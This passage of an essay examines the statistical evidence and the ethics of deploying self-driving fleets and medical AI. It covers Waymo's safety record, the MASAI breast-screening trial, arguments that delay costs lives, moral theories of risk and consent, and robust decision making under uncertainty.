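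A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have two deaths or fewer about 37% of the time, so two against 3.25 is weak evidence of an improvement. The comparison also mixes units, because the 3.25 is a number of people killed, while the list is of fatal crashes in which a Waymo was involved. Counted by involvement, a fatal collision between two cars counts once for each car. The IIHS data allows a fairer comparison. Human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles, which comes to 6 over Waymo's distance.

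Waymo's two are well below that, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would do as well only about 6% of the time. This narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold, so Waymo is still unproven on deaths. Another 14 million miles without a fatal crash would have been enough, and Quartz's figure of 220 million miles up to March suggests that the fleet drives that far in less than a month. The cars would have changed very little in that time. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to test for a difference in deaths, and it doesn't report them separately.

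It would be surprising if a fleet with 95% fewer serious crashes killed more people than human drivers do. That could happen only if its few serious crashes were unusually deadly. The record so far shows no sign of this, but it contains too few deaths to rule it out.

### New software, new roads and rare events

The rule of three assumes that every mile carries the same risk and that future miles will be like past ones. Waymo changes its software regularly, and its 271 million miles combine many versions. Waymo correctly points out that safety researchers often group different versions of a technology, and that splitting the miles would make the statistics weaker. But suppose the current version has driven 30 million of those miles without a death. On that evidence alone, the upper bound on its death rate is 10 per 100 million miles, about eight times the human rate. To claim a lower bound,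 Waymo has to argue that the current version is similar enough to the old ones for their miles to count. The argument would also have to cover a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, on which Waymo has been preparing to run its software.

New places raise the same problem. Both sets of crash figures exclude freeways, where Waymo has only recently begun to carry passengers. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered the company to stop driving on the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard". According to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026), the company linked the stoppage to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Hundreds of millions of miles on city streets had evidently not shown how the cars would handle roadworks on a freeway. Snow is another gap. The five cities in Waymo's data get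 hardly any, but in July the company was preparing to go driverless in Denver.

Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other places or other companies. The warning about other companies is worth taking seriously, because Waymo's good record would have been a poor guide to Cruise's. In 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and the company stopped driverless operations that October.

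Miles can be the wrong thing to count when events are rare. Waymo recalled its software after one of its cars entered a flooded lane in San Antonio. A fleet may drive 10 million miles between serious floods, and those miles provide almost no evidence about how it handles them. Miles are also a poor measure of the risk from a bad update that reaches every car at once. If a company has sent out 200 updates without a disaster, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/200, or 1.5%, on the chance of disaster per update. However many miles its cars have driven, a company that sends out 50 updates a year can't rule out an average of one disaster every 16 months.

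### Counting partial evidence

These standards leave out a lot of information. Before a new version carries its first passenger, engineers have driven it on test tracks, run it through simulations and compared it with its predecessors. A Bayesian uses all of this to set a starting probability, called a *prior*, and then adjusts it according to how much more likely the new evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other.

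The experts in the city example have a prior of 80% that the fleet is good (50 deaths a year) and 20% that it is flawed (130). Suppose the fleet first drives a distance over which human drivers would be expected to cause 2 deaths. A good fleet would be expected to cause 1 death over that distance, and a flawed one 2.6. If nobody dies, the evidence favors the good fleet by

e^(−1) / e^(−2.6) ≈ 5 to 1.

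The odds were 4 to 1, so they become about 20 to 1. The experts should now be 95% confident that the fleet is good, and the number of deaths they expect it to cause falls from 66 a year to 54. By the rule of three, the same record would not be enough to show that the fleet is as safe as human drivers. That would take a distance over which 3 deaths would be expected at the human rate. One death would leave the experts slightly more confident than before, at 88%, because a flawed fleet would probably have killed more. Three deaths would lower their confidence to 53%.

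Simulation can also provide evidence, but its weight depends on how often the simulation is right. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated their software in place of each driver. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software doesn't repeat fatal human mistakes, but much weaker evidence about mistakes only a machine would make, because the researchers began with crashes that humans had caused.

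A common way to use data from past versions is to count their miles at a discount. If engineers think the old software is a fairly good guide to the new, they might count 100 million old miles as 50 million new ones. But the data don't determine the right discount, and a company with a fleet to sell has reason to choose a small one. The prior has the same weakness, because more data may not correct it. If the hidden flaw only shows up in floods, both hypotheses predict the dry-weather record equally well, and the experts should stay at 80% however long that record gets.

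### Two medical studies

Waymo's figures come from observing cars in places the company chose, so the comparison may not be fair. Medical researchers can often remove that doubt by assigning patients to treatments at random. With enough patients, the groups will be similar in every respect except the treatment, including respects nobody thought to measure.

In Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, which appeared in *Science* in October 2026, researchers gave the system and the physicians the same simulated cases, so differences between patients couldn't explain why the system scored 83% and the physicians 36% on the hardest ones. That is a sound design for measuring diagnostic skill on those cases. But simulated patients don't get sicker while waiting for a test, and the cases came from a medical journal and had all eventually been solved. Most people who come to a clinic with a headache have nothing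 seriously wrong with them, and a system that searches hard for rare diseases could send many of them for needless scans. The study also compared the AI with doctors, whereas a hospital would more likely want to know how doctors perform with the AI's help.

In the MASAI trial in Sweden, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice in much of Europe. In the other group, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk, sent most of them to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas for them to check. Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that screening with AI found 338 cancers, compared with 262 without it, and cut the number of readings by 44%.

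Finding more cancers isn't necessarily an improvement, since some would never have caused harm. So the trial's main measure was *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Many of these are cancers that the screening missed or that grow quickly. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2026 that there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI (82 cases) and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it (93 cases). That is 12% fewer with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers concluded that screening with AI was no worse than standard screening, within a margin they had set in advance, but they did not conclude that it was better on this measure.

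MASAI is much better evidence for deployment than Microsoft's result, even though 82 cases against 93 is far less striking than a gap of 47 percentage points. This is because MASAI tested the system in the job it would do, with radiologists who could overrule it, and followed what happened to the women afterwards. But it tested only one AI product at a few Swedish sites, and even 106,000 women were too few to show whether the system reduces deaths from breast cancer. As with Waymo's fleet, there is good evidence on a more common outcome and little on deaths.

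### When it is ethical to randomize

A doctor who believes one treatment is better seems to wrong the half of her patients who are randomly assigned the other. The philosopher Benjamin Freedman gave the standard answer in *The New England Journal of Medicine* in 1987. He argued that the ethics of a trial depend on *clinical equipoise*, which is honest disagreement among experts about which treatment is better. A doctor may prefer one treatment and still take part in the trial, as long as she recognizes that well-informed colleagues disagree with her. Freedman proposed this in place of a stricter standard, which required each doctor to be perfectly undecided between the two treatments. Hardly any trial could meet that standard, since a single good result would be enough to give a doctor a preference.

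Equipoise ends when the evidence would persuade the experts who had disagreed. In 1986, researchers stopped a trial of the AIDS drug AZT after 19 of 137 patients on the placebo had died, compared with 1 of 145 on the drug.

Most results are less clear, and checking them too often can make a useless treatment look effective. If researchers test at the 5% level five times during a trial of a useless drug, they have about a 14% chance of seeing a false benefit at least once. Trials therefore usually have an independent committee that reviews the data on a schedule and requires much stronger evidence to stop early than it would at the end.

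By this standard, a randomized trial of MAI-DxO would be ethical now, because doctors reasonably disagree about whether it will perform as well with patients as it does on benchmarks. For breast screening, MASAI has made it harder to justify withholding AI, especially where radiologists are scarce, but experts can still disagree about how many of the extra cancers found with AI needed treatment.

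Equipoise can also end for one use of a system and continue for another. It would be hard to defend randomly assigning passengers in Phoenix to human drivers to find out whether Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries on ordinary streets. Experts would have good reason to disagree about whether the cars are safer on a snowy freeway, but a randomized trial there would still involve other road users who had not consented to it.

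Equipoise is harder to apply in the city example, where the experts all expect deployment to lower deaths from 100 a year to 66. If they judge only by expected deaths, they have no disagreement for a trial to settle, and therefore no equipoise. Yet none of them knows whether the fleet has the flaw. Suppose the city randomly chose half of its districts for the new fleet, and that each half would have 50 deaths a year without it. The expected toll would be 83 a year, 17 fewer than if the city refused the fleet and 17 more than if it deployed the fleet everywhere.

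## The argument that waiting costs lives

The experts in the city example expect 34 more people to die for every year that the city keeps its human drivers. If they are right, every extra trial or consultation costs lives, unless it prevents a worse mistake. People who favor early deployment argue from four premises:

1. The status quo kills people.
2. The new system would probably kill fewer.
3. The system improves with use, so starting early also makes it safer later.
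4. A death from delay counts as much as a death from deployment.

They conclude that regulators should allow the system as soon as its expected harm is lower than that of the status quo.

Nobody disputes that human drivers kill people. The argument for deploying now also requires the new system to kill fewer people in expectation. It isn't enough that the system would probably kill fewer, because a small chance of it killing many more could raise the expected number of deaths. The claims about improvement and about the moral weight of each death are more contentious.

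### Templeton's case for haste

The boldest version of the argument is in Brad Templeton's *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*. Templeton, who was at Google during its early road tests, estimates that delaying driverless cars by a year would lead to 10,000 to 20,000 extra deaths in the United States and 300,000 to a million worldwide. He also estimates that each day of delay would lead to 30 to 80 American deaths. Eighty a day is about 29,000 a year, which is well above his yearly estimate, so these figures are very rough. He writes that people normally have to justify only the risks they take, but here "we must also ask to justify caution."

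Templeton's estimates exceed the number of lives a new fleet could save in its first year, when it can replace only a few drivers. He argues that a late start also postpones every later stage of growth. Suppose the city's new fleet takes over another tenth of the driving each year. In expectation, it saves 3.4 lives in the first year, 6.8 in the second, and 34 in the tenth and every year after that. If it starts a year late, it saves 3.4 fewer lives in each of those ten years. The total loss is 34 lives, the same as if the fleet could have replaced every driver at once.

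This depends on the fleet never catching up. If the company spent the year of delay building cars, and then took over a fifth of the driving as soon as it started, the delay would lead to only 3.4 additional deaths. Templeton thinks the fleet is unlikely to catch up this way, though he notes that smartphones spread much faster than television did. RAND researchers have modeled how delay would affect the number of deaths under many different assumptions.

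Templeton also argues that even reckless testing could save lives overall. A car that killed one person every million miles, about 80 times the human rate, would kill 100 people in 100 million miles of testing. If the testing led to a car that killed one person every 500 million miles, and that car replaced human drivers for a trillion miles a year, or about 30% of the American total, 2,000 people a year would die on those miles instead of 12,500. If the testing brought that car forward by a year, it would save 10,500 lives and kill 100 people.

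The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the reckless testing brings the safe car forward by a year and that no safer testing would do so. Templeton himself doesn't recommend recklessness. He wants companies to avoid any risk they could remove by spending money rather than time, for example by paying for good safety drivers, who take over when the software fails. He also accepts that if driverless cars never become safer than human drivers, everyone who died during their development will have died for nothing.

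### Does a system need the public to improve?

Templeton thinks driverless cars learn mostly from miles on real roads. A human driver's fatal mistake teaches other drivers almost nothing, but when a driverless car makes a mistake, its engineers find out at once and can correct the whole fleet, so in theory, he writes, a driverless car never makes the same mistake twice.

In practice, a problem can recur after a company tries to fix it, as Waymo's did with construction zones. Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026, and in June it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). It gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. On November 5, three of its cars drove into a construction closure on Highway 101 (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis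 crash far less than humans*). This was one of two incidents that led California to ban Waymo from freeways. The regulator cited "recurring incursions" despite Waymo's corrective actions (quoted in Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

The same episode also supports Templeton, because some faults evidently survive a lot of testing. Waymo had tested on freeways for years before it began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, and its cars still couldn't handle roadworks reliably.

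However, learning on public roads doesn't require a full public service. Since the ban, Waymo has continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. By Templeton's own account, Waymo caused only one minor accident in its first 10 million miles, nearly all of them driven with safety drivers. In the comments on his post *Trolleys, Risk and Consequences* (2019), he says such testing puts the public at slightly less risk than ordinary driving does.

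A commenter there doubted that road tests had sped up development at all. He thought most of the progress came from general advances in AI, and that companies should rely on "shadow testing," in which a person drives while engineers check what the software would have done. Templeton replied that nearly everyone who has worked on these cars disagrees. Those people have relevant expertise, but they also have a reason to think their road tests were worthwhile.

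Bad road tests may teach very little. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. *Self-driving cars can't be perfectly safe* (Evans, 2018) argues that an attentive human driver would probably have avoided her, and that the car had failed at a basic task. Uber could have looked for that fault on a test track.

How much this matters depends on how bad the hidden flaw could be. Suppose a year of citywide service would reveal the flaw in either of the city's possible fleets, and the repaired fleet would then kill 50 people a year. The alternative is to wait a year while the company runs a small, harmless trial that might find the flaw. The table gives expected deaths over ten years. Human drivers would kill 1,000 people in that time.

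| | Deploy now | Wait a year, trial finds any flaw | Wait a year, trial misses any flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fleet | 516 | 550 | 566 |
| Rival fleet | 595 | 550 | 645 |

Waiting to deploy the new fleet leads to more deaths whether or not a small trial would find a flaw. Waiting to deploy the rival saves 45 lives if the trial would find the flaw, but leads to 50 more deaths if it wouldn't. So the city should consider what kind of flaw it is worried about. A small trial will probably reveal that a car can't see pedestrians at night, but it could easily miss a flaw that causes failures only in a flood.

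### What a backlash would cost

A disaster can delay a technology, and the lives lost during the delay count against deploying early. Uber had to stop all its driverless tests after Herzberg's death. Templeton accepts that a public backlash could reverse his conclusion, so it's worth working out how long a backlash would have to last to do that in the city.

Suppose that the city can deploy the new fleet everywhere now or wait a year, and that:

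- if it waits, a trial finds any flaw, the company fixes it, and the fleet kills 50 people a year from then on;
- if it deploys now and the fleet is flawed, which has a 20% chance, public anger leads the city to ban all driverless cars after the first year;
- the ban lasts *B* years, during which human drivers kill 100 people a year, and then a repaired fleet returns and kills 50.

Deploying now saves an expected 34 lives in the first year. Each year of the ban costs 50 lives, so the expected loss from a backlash is 0.2 × 50 × *B*, or 10*B*. The two are equal when

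10*B* = 34, so *B* = 3.4 years.

If a ban would last longer than that, the city should wait. A good fleet might provoke a ban too, since it would still kill about one person a week. If the overall chance of a ban were 50%, the break-even point would fall to about 16 months. On the other hand, the calculation overstates the benefit of waiting, because it assumes that the trial would find the flaw. If the trial missed it, waiting would only delay the disaster.

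The result depends heavily on how other cities react. Suppose nine more cities of the same size plan to adopt the fleet next year whatever the first city does, but would join in a ban. Each year of the ban then leads to 500 additional deaths instead of 50, and the break-even point drops to about four months. But if those nine cities are waiting for the first city's results, they will all start a year later if it waits a year, and the break-even point rises to nearly five years. A city that goes first therefore risks other cities' safety as well as its own, but may also help them.

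Past reactions have varied widely. Templeton notes that several people died while using Tesla's Autopilot without any visible effect on the company's sales, while Toyota suffered badly over sticking accelerator pedals even though, by his account, investigators found no real problem. After California's ban, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, although nobody had been hurt. But it kept carrying passengers on ordinary streets, and neither the Uber death nor Cruise's 2023 accident stopped other companies for long. A ban of several years on every company would be new, as would a fleet that killed 130 people in one city.

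Companies can affect how the public reacts. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that people accept a technology more readily when they understand its limits, and that companies should be more open about the remote staff who help the cars. A company that worries only about backlash might play down its crashes and justify the secrecy as a way to save lives. That would deprive regulators of the evidence they need to find a flaw, and the backlash would probably be worse if the public found out.

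### Who gains from believing it

Companies that make driverless cars have an interest in this argument because early deployment brings them revenue, data and a lead over competitors, while pedestrians and other drivers share the danger. After Herzberg's death, Evans suggested that Uber was arguably exploiting the public for its own research. A company that can weigh thousands of future lives against a handful of present ones can make almost any risk look justified.

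Having an interest in the argument doesn't make it wrong, and other people have an interest in rejecting it. Taxi drivers may lose their jobs. A regulator will have to answer for deaths caused by a fleet she approves, but she will probably never meet anyone who blames her for a death that a good fleet would have prevented if she hadn't held it back.

One test of a company's sincerity is whether it helps its competitors become safer. If delay causes deaths, a crash avoided by a rival's car matters just as much as one avoided by the company's own, so the company should publish its crash data and the lessons from its mistakes. It should also support independent checks on its estimates, because the whole case for deploying quickly depends on them.

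### Causing deaths and failing to prevent them

The claim that every death counts equally conflicts with most people's view that it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save someone. Philosophers call this the distinction between *doing and allowing harm*. For example, a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with his organs. If the city approves the fleet, it helps to bring about the deaths the fleet causes, whereas if it refuses, careless human drivers cause the deaths.

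Deployment also changes who dies. *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, 2014) quotes the philosopher Patrick Lin, who imagined driverless cars cutting annual American road deaths from 32,000 to 16,000. The cars might save 20,000 people but kill 4,000 others who would have lived. Lin found this "trading" of lives troubling.

If causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, the decision depends on how much worse. In Lin's example, someone who thought it four times as bad would still favor the cars, because 4 × 4,000 is less than 20,000. At five times as bad, the two sides would be equal. A stricter approach is to hold the city responsible for everyone the fleet kills, including those who would have died anyway. The fleet's expected 66 deaths would then outweigh the 100 from human driving if each counted a little more than one and a half times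 as much.

So the objection has force against a modest or doubtful improvement but is much weaker against a large one. On Waymo's figures for its most serious crashes, the benefit would be cancelled out only if causing such a crash were about 19 times as bad as allowing one.

Some people reject this kind of weighing. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin themselves hold that a state may not violate one person's basic rights to benefit others, however large the benefit. Anyone who holds this view needs a different argument for deployment, and there are three main ones.

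A city that bans a fleet of self-driving cars is acting, and can't claim to be a bystander. A company that decides not to launch only fails to save people, but the city uses the law to stop a company and its willing passengers. If a man holds back a lifeguard and a swimmer drowns, we wouldn't say that he only failed to help. The comparison isn't perfect, because the lifeguard endangers nobody, while the fleet will kill some people who would otherwise have lived. The police may hold back a rescuer who would have to drive through a crowd, and the city may have similar grounds for a ban, but it is still responsible for intervening.

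Second, the city already licenses human drivers, who kill 100 people a year. Templeton counts teenagers among the most dangerous drivers, but the city licenses them too, partly because they need practice to become safe adult drivers. If the city is responsible for deaths caused by a fleet it licenses, it should also be responsible for deaths caused by the drivers it licenses. One difference is that a careless driver is more directly responsible for a death than the city that licensed him, and the courts can punish him. When software kills someone, it may be hard to find anyone as clearly at fault, so more of the responsibility may fall on the officials who approved it.

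Third, the fleet may reduce everyone's risk, which is Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's reply to Lin. They compare the choice to advising a friend to fly from Egypt to South Africa because flying is safer than going by boat, which is good advice even if the plane crashes. Similarly, a glued-in windshield may occasionally delay a rescue and cost someone's life, but fitting it was still in that person's interest. If the city has a million residents who all face the same danger, the fleet lowers each one's expected risk of dying on the road from 1 in 10,000 a year to about 1 in 15,000. On this view, approving the fleet doesn't sacrifice anyone, because the city doesn't know who will die and the decision improves everyone's chances.

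Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin add that the reply fails if an identifiable group faces a higher risk. Evans gives an example. About 32,000 people died on United States roads each year, 5,000 to 6,000 of them pedestrians. A driverless system could halve the total to 16,000 while doubling pedestrian deaths to 12,000. People in cars would be far safer, but pedestrians would have good reason to object.

A self-driving fleet could reduce total injuries while increasing the risk to some groups. Waymo's record doesn't show this for pedestrians. According to Sataua, the company reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers would have had, a larger reduction than for injury crashes overall. But another company's cars might be worse at detecting people on foot. Careful drivers may also be less safe in a fleet that is safer than the average driver than they would be driving themselves.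 A regulator who defends deployment because it reduces total injuries needs figures for each group as well as the total.

### Would people have agreed?

Nobody asks a pedestrian for permission before a driverless taxi passes her. Supporters of deployment might reply that she would have agreed if someone had explained that the fleet made her safer, which philosophers call *hypothetical consent*. Hypothetical consent is a good reason to treat an unconscious patient, because nobody can ask her, but a poor reason to operate on a patient who is awake and refuses.

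A city can ask its residents for consent through elections, hearings or a referendum, and they may refuse. Most people in the surveys on driverless cars wanted them to be much safer than an average driver, so many might reject a fleet expected to cut deaths by only a third. Hypothetical consent therefore tends to mean the consent of an imaginary resident who cares only about her chance of dying, while real residents may also care about who controls the cars, who profits from them and who is held responsible for mistakes.

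But the city can't require everyone's actual consent either. If each resident had a veto, one person who distrusted software could block the fleet, and another who feared human drivers could keep human drivers off the roads too. A fair public decision is probably the best a city can do, though even that is unavailable when everyone alive is at risk.

The commenter who argued with Templeton suggested a more modest principle. People who use public roads accept some danger, he wrote, but a company shouldn't expose them to a significantly higher risk without their permission, even to save lives later. This seems right. It would let the city approve the new fleet if the fleet lowers everyone's risk, but it would rule out the test car in Templeton's most extreme calculation, which is 80 times as dangerous as a human driver.

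### What compensation can repair

Money can compensate for some of the harm to people who never agreed to the risk. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, asks when people could reasonably reject a rule that exposes them to danger. His example is Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but loses an arm to falling aircraft debris. Ten million people live under the flight paths, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury, so about ten will probably be injured.

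Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for the loss. The airlines could pay each victim that amount, or they could pay all ten million people 50 cents each for bearing the risk. The two offers have the same expected value. Yet Endörfer argues that it would be callous to tell Jeb, after the accident, that his 50 cents had settled the matter. Philosophers disagree about whether to judge a risk by people's prospects beforehand or by what happens to them, and Endörfer takes the second view. If he is right, the city should make sure that the people its fleet injures are compensated for the actual harm, even if the fleet lowers everyone's risk.

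Offering to compensate victims doesn't make every risk acceptable. Endörfer points out that nobody may fire a mostly loaded revolver at other people's legs, even if they fully compensate them afterwards. A company that skips an obvious safety test is in a similar position, since its victims have a complaint about how it treated them as well as about their injuries.

Compensation can support a victim's family but can't repair a death, so for deaths Endörfer compares numbers. We let ambulances break traffic rules, even though one may occasionally kill someone, because more people would die if ambulances had to obey them. Suppose one person would die under one rule and two under another. If we choose to save the one, the second of the two can complain that we gave her life no weight. The same reasoning supports deploying a fleet that would kill 66 people instead of 100. It doesn't support deploying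 a fleet whose only advantage is cheaper rides, because a lower fare isn't comparable to a life.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin propose that everyone who uses driverless cars should share the cost of crashes through a tax or compulsory insurance, perhaps based on mileage. They think it would be unfair to put the whole cost on the passenger in the car that crashed, since he did nothing that other passengers didn't do. A fund like this should pay everyone the cars injure, because nobody can tell which victims would have escaped injury with human drivers.

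Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin also think that if driverless cars save lives, the state has a reason to limit manufacturers' liability so that lawsuits don't stop development. The argument about delay is therefore worth a lot of money to a company. They would keep some liability as an incentive to improve the cars, and full liability for a company that knowingly sold a dangerous one. The city could go further and make the operator pay for most of the harm, which would also show whether the company trusts its own safety estimate.

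### Who should bear the risk

Engineers can influence who gets hurt when a driverless car crashes. In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen argues that the danger should fall first on whoever chose to create it. Suppose a well-maintained driverless car goes out of control and must either hit a woman sunbathing in a park or plunge into a ravine with its passenger. Kauppinen thinks the car should normally head for the ravine. The passenger isn't to blame, but he chose to travel in a machine that he knew might endanger others, and the woman made no such choice. Since the passenger's responsibility is slight, Kauppinen also suggests a lottery in which he would face, say, four-fifths of the risk.

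Kauppinen criticizes Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin for treating the passenger as merely unlucky. He argues that being blameless doesn't mean someone else should bear the consequences of your choice. He also doubts that driverless cars would "save the right lives." If three drunk students jump in front of a truck, a human driver may realize that they caused the danger and refuse to swerve into an innocent man on the sidewalk. A car that only minimizes the number of deaths would hit the man.

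Such dilemmas are probably very rare, but the same point applies to the city's figures. Suppose 40 of the 100 people killed each year are reckless drivers who die in crashes they caused, and the other 60 are innocent. If everyone the new fleet kills is innocent, its expected toll of 66 means six more innocent deaths a year than before, even though total deaths fall by about a third. Without the hidden flaw, the fleet would kill 50 people a year, reducing both innocent deaths and total deaths.

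A city might reasonably give extra weight to pedestrians and others who didn't create the danger. But giving no weight to a drunk driver's life would be harsh, and Kauppinen doesn't suggest that. He accepts that some additional unjust harm may be tolerable if it is rare and the overall benefit is large enough.

### A duty to stop driving

If a safer alternative makes it wrong to keep driverless cars off the road, it may eventually make human driving wrong as well. The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard argued in 2017 that once driverless cars are safer, a human driver will be "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot." Bhargava and Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, develop the idea in more detail. They argue that driving will become impermissible when driverless cars:

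- are as easy to obtain as ordinary cars;
- cost about the same;
- do the job as well and as reliably;
- impose less risk of death and injury on other people.

Bhargava and Berkey's main premise is that nobody may use a significantly more dangerous means to an end when a safer one is equally available, works about as well and costs about the same. They would count even a 5 or 10% increase in risk as significant. They think a stronger principle explains why drunk driving is wrong: people must accept a modest burden, such as calling a taxi, to avoid putting others in more danger. By the same reasoning, someone who insists on driving when a safer self-driving car would take him to the same place endangers others unnecessarily. They don't think the pleasure of driving excuses this, and enthusiasts could still use private tracks.

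Bhargava and Berkey also favor an eventual ban on selling new human-driven cars for public roads, though people who couldn't afford a replacement could keep their old cars for some time. They compare the ban to compulsory vaccination, because each person's choice affects how well everyone else is protected. Driverless cars can coordinate with one another, so their benefits should grow faster than their numbers. Bhargava and Berkey cite estimates that driverless cars would save 1,100 American lives a year if they made up 10% of vehicles, 9,600 at 50% and 21,700 at 90%.

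Anyone who accepts the usual case against drunk driving will find the principle hard to reject, but its conditions are hard to meet. Bhargava and Berkey mean cars that never need a person's attention and can go anywhere an ordinary car can. Waymo's taxis serve only certain cities and currently do not use freeways, so most trips in the United States have no driverless alternative.

Banning human driving should also require much stronger evidence than allowing the fleet. If the city only allows the fleet, residents who distrust it can still drive, and the city can withdraw the cars if they prove flawed. If the city bans human driving because there is an 80% chance that the fleet is good, it forces everyone to accept the 20% chance that it isn't. After enough years, few people would still be able to drive if the fleet had to stop.

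## Robust decision making: choosing without agreed probabilities

The experts in the city example agree on a 20% chance of a hidden flaw in the new fleet, but real experts often can't agree on such a number. One engineer might put the chance at 5% because she trusts the testing, while another puts it at 60% because he has seen similar software fail. *Robust decision making* (RDM) lets analysts choose a policy without first settling on a probability. They test each policy in many possible futures and look for one that does acceptably in most of them.

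Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed the method at RAND in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), for decisions whose effects last for decades. They argued that any single forecast that far ahead is almost certain to be wrong, and that a policy designed around the best guess may then fail badly. They thought decision-makers should spend less effort on predicting the future and more on finding actions that would work reasonably well across a wide range of futures.

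### How the method works

The analysts begin by agreeing on four things with the people who have a stake in the decision. For the city, these might be:

- **Policies:** ban the fleet, allow it everywhere, or allow it only in some districts.
- **Uncertainties:** whether the fleet has a flaw, how quickly the company would fix it, and how fast human driving is improving.
- **Measures:** total deaths a year, or perhaps deaths among pedestrians, since residents may disagree about what matters most.
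- **Relationships:** a model that calculates the number of deaths from a policy and a set of assumptions about the uncertainties.

A computer then runs every policy through hundreds or even millions of futures, each a complete set of guesses about the uncertainties. Analysts can drop a future if it conflicts with something they know. But Lempert and colleagues advise them to keep doubtful ones, because leaving out an important future does more damage than including an impossible one.

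Next, the analysts look for futures in which a promising policy fails, and for what those futures have in common. Lempert, Groves and colleagues (2006), in *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios*, describe this as identifying the clusters of futures to which a policy is vulnerable. The city might find that the fleet rarely does badly unless it has a flaw that affects wet roads and the company is slow to fix it. It could then keep the cars parked during storms and run the revised policy through all the futures again. The revision would lead to some additional deaths in futures where the cars drive well in the rain. The analysts therefore report the downsides of each safeguard as well as the harm it prevents, and leave the final choice to the city.

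*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an early study in which Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for low-carbon technology and a combination of the two across 1,611 futures. The combination could beat the tax alone if buyers had varied preferences and the new technologies got better or cheaper as more people adopted them. Robalino and Lempert then mapped how likely these conditions, and severe climate damage, would have to be for the combination to be the better choice. Policymakers could compare that map with their own beliefs without first agreeing on probabilities.

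Robust policies often include a plan for changing course. When Lempert and colleagues applied the method to global sustainable development, they found that no fixed strategy was robust, and they turned to strategies that change in response to events. For the city, that would mean deciding in advance the crash figures at which it would expand the fleet or withdraw the cars.

### Regret

RDM analysts often compare policies by their *regret*, which is how much worse a policy does than the best available policy would have done in the same future. If the measure is deaths, then

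regret = deaths under the chosen policy − deaths under the best available policy.

If the new fleet is good, the best policy is to deploy it everywhere, which leads to 50 deaths a year. Keeping human drivers leads to 100, a regret of 50. If the fleet is flawed, the best policy is to keep human drivers, because deploying the fleet leads to 130 deaths a year instead of 100, a regret of 30.

| Policy | Deaths if the fleet is good | Deaths if it is flawed | Regret if good | Regret if flawed | Largest regret |
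|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep human drivers | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Deploy everywhere | 50 | 130 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Deploy to 62.5% of traffic | 68.75 | 118.75 | 18.75 | 18.75 | 18.75 |

The *minimax regret* rule, which comes from the statistician L. J. Savage, picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. If the city has to choose between all and nothing, the rule favors deployment. (Maximin, which looks only at each policy's worst outcome, would keep the human drivers, because 100 deaths are better than 130.)

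The city can do better by deploying the fleet to only a share *x* of traffic. Assuming that deaths change in proportion to that share, the regret is 50(1 − *x*) if the fleet is good and 30*x* if it is flawed. Raising *x* lowers the first figure and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

50(1 − *x*) = 30*x*, so *x* = 0.625.

The largest regret is then 18.75 deaths a year. This calculation doesn't use the chance of a flaw, but 62.5% is also the chance of a flaw at which deployment stops saving lives in expectation. The two percentages match because both come from comparing a possible gain of 50 lives with a possible loss of 30.

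If the experts' 20% estimate is right, partial deployment leads to about 79 expected deaths a year, compared with 66 for full deployment. The city would be accepting about 13 more expected deaths a year to protect itself against an error in that estimate, although it would also learn something from the cars it did allow.

Minimax regret would allow the rival fleet, which might kill 1,000 people a year, only about 5% of traffic. That seems sensible, but one extreme forecast can distort the rule's recommendation. Suppose one resident insists that the new fleet's flaw could kill 5,000 people a year, and the analysts add that future to the list. The new fleet's recommended share falls from 62.5% to 1%, however few people believe the resident. Lempert and colleagues note that Savage recognized this kind of problem. The rule can overreact to unlikely disasters, it ignores how many people hold a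 view, and participants can manipulate it by lying. Lempert and colleagues therefore use a looser standard, under which a policy is robust if its regret is small in a wide range of futures, and they look separately at the futures where it does worst.

### Kalra and Groves on waiting for better cars

*The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) applied robust decision making to driverless cars in the United States. It compared three policies, which would allow the cars to be sold once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. Kalra and Groves had both contributed to *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013), a RAND summary of the method.

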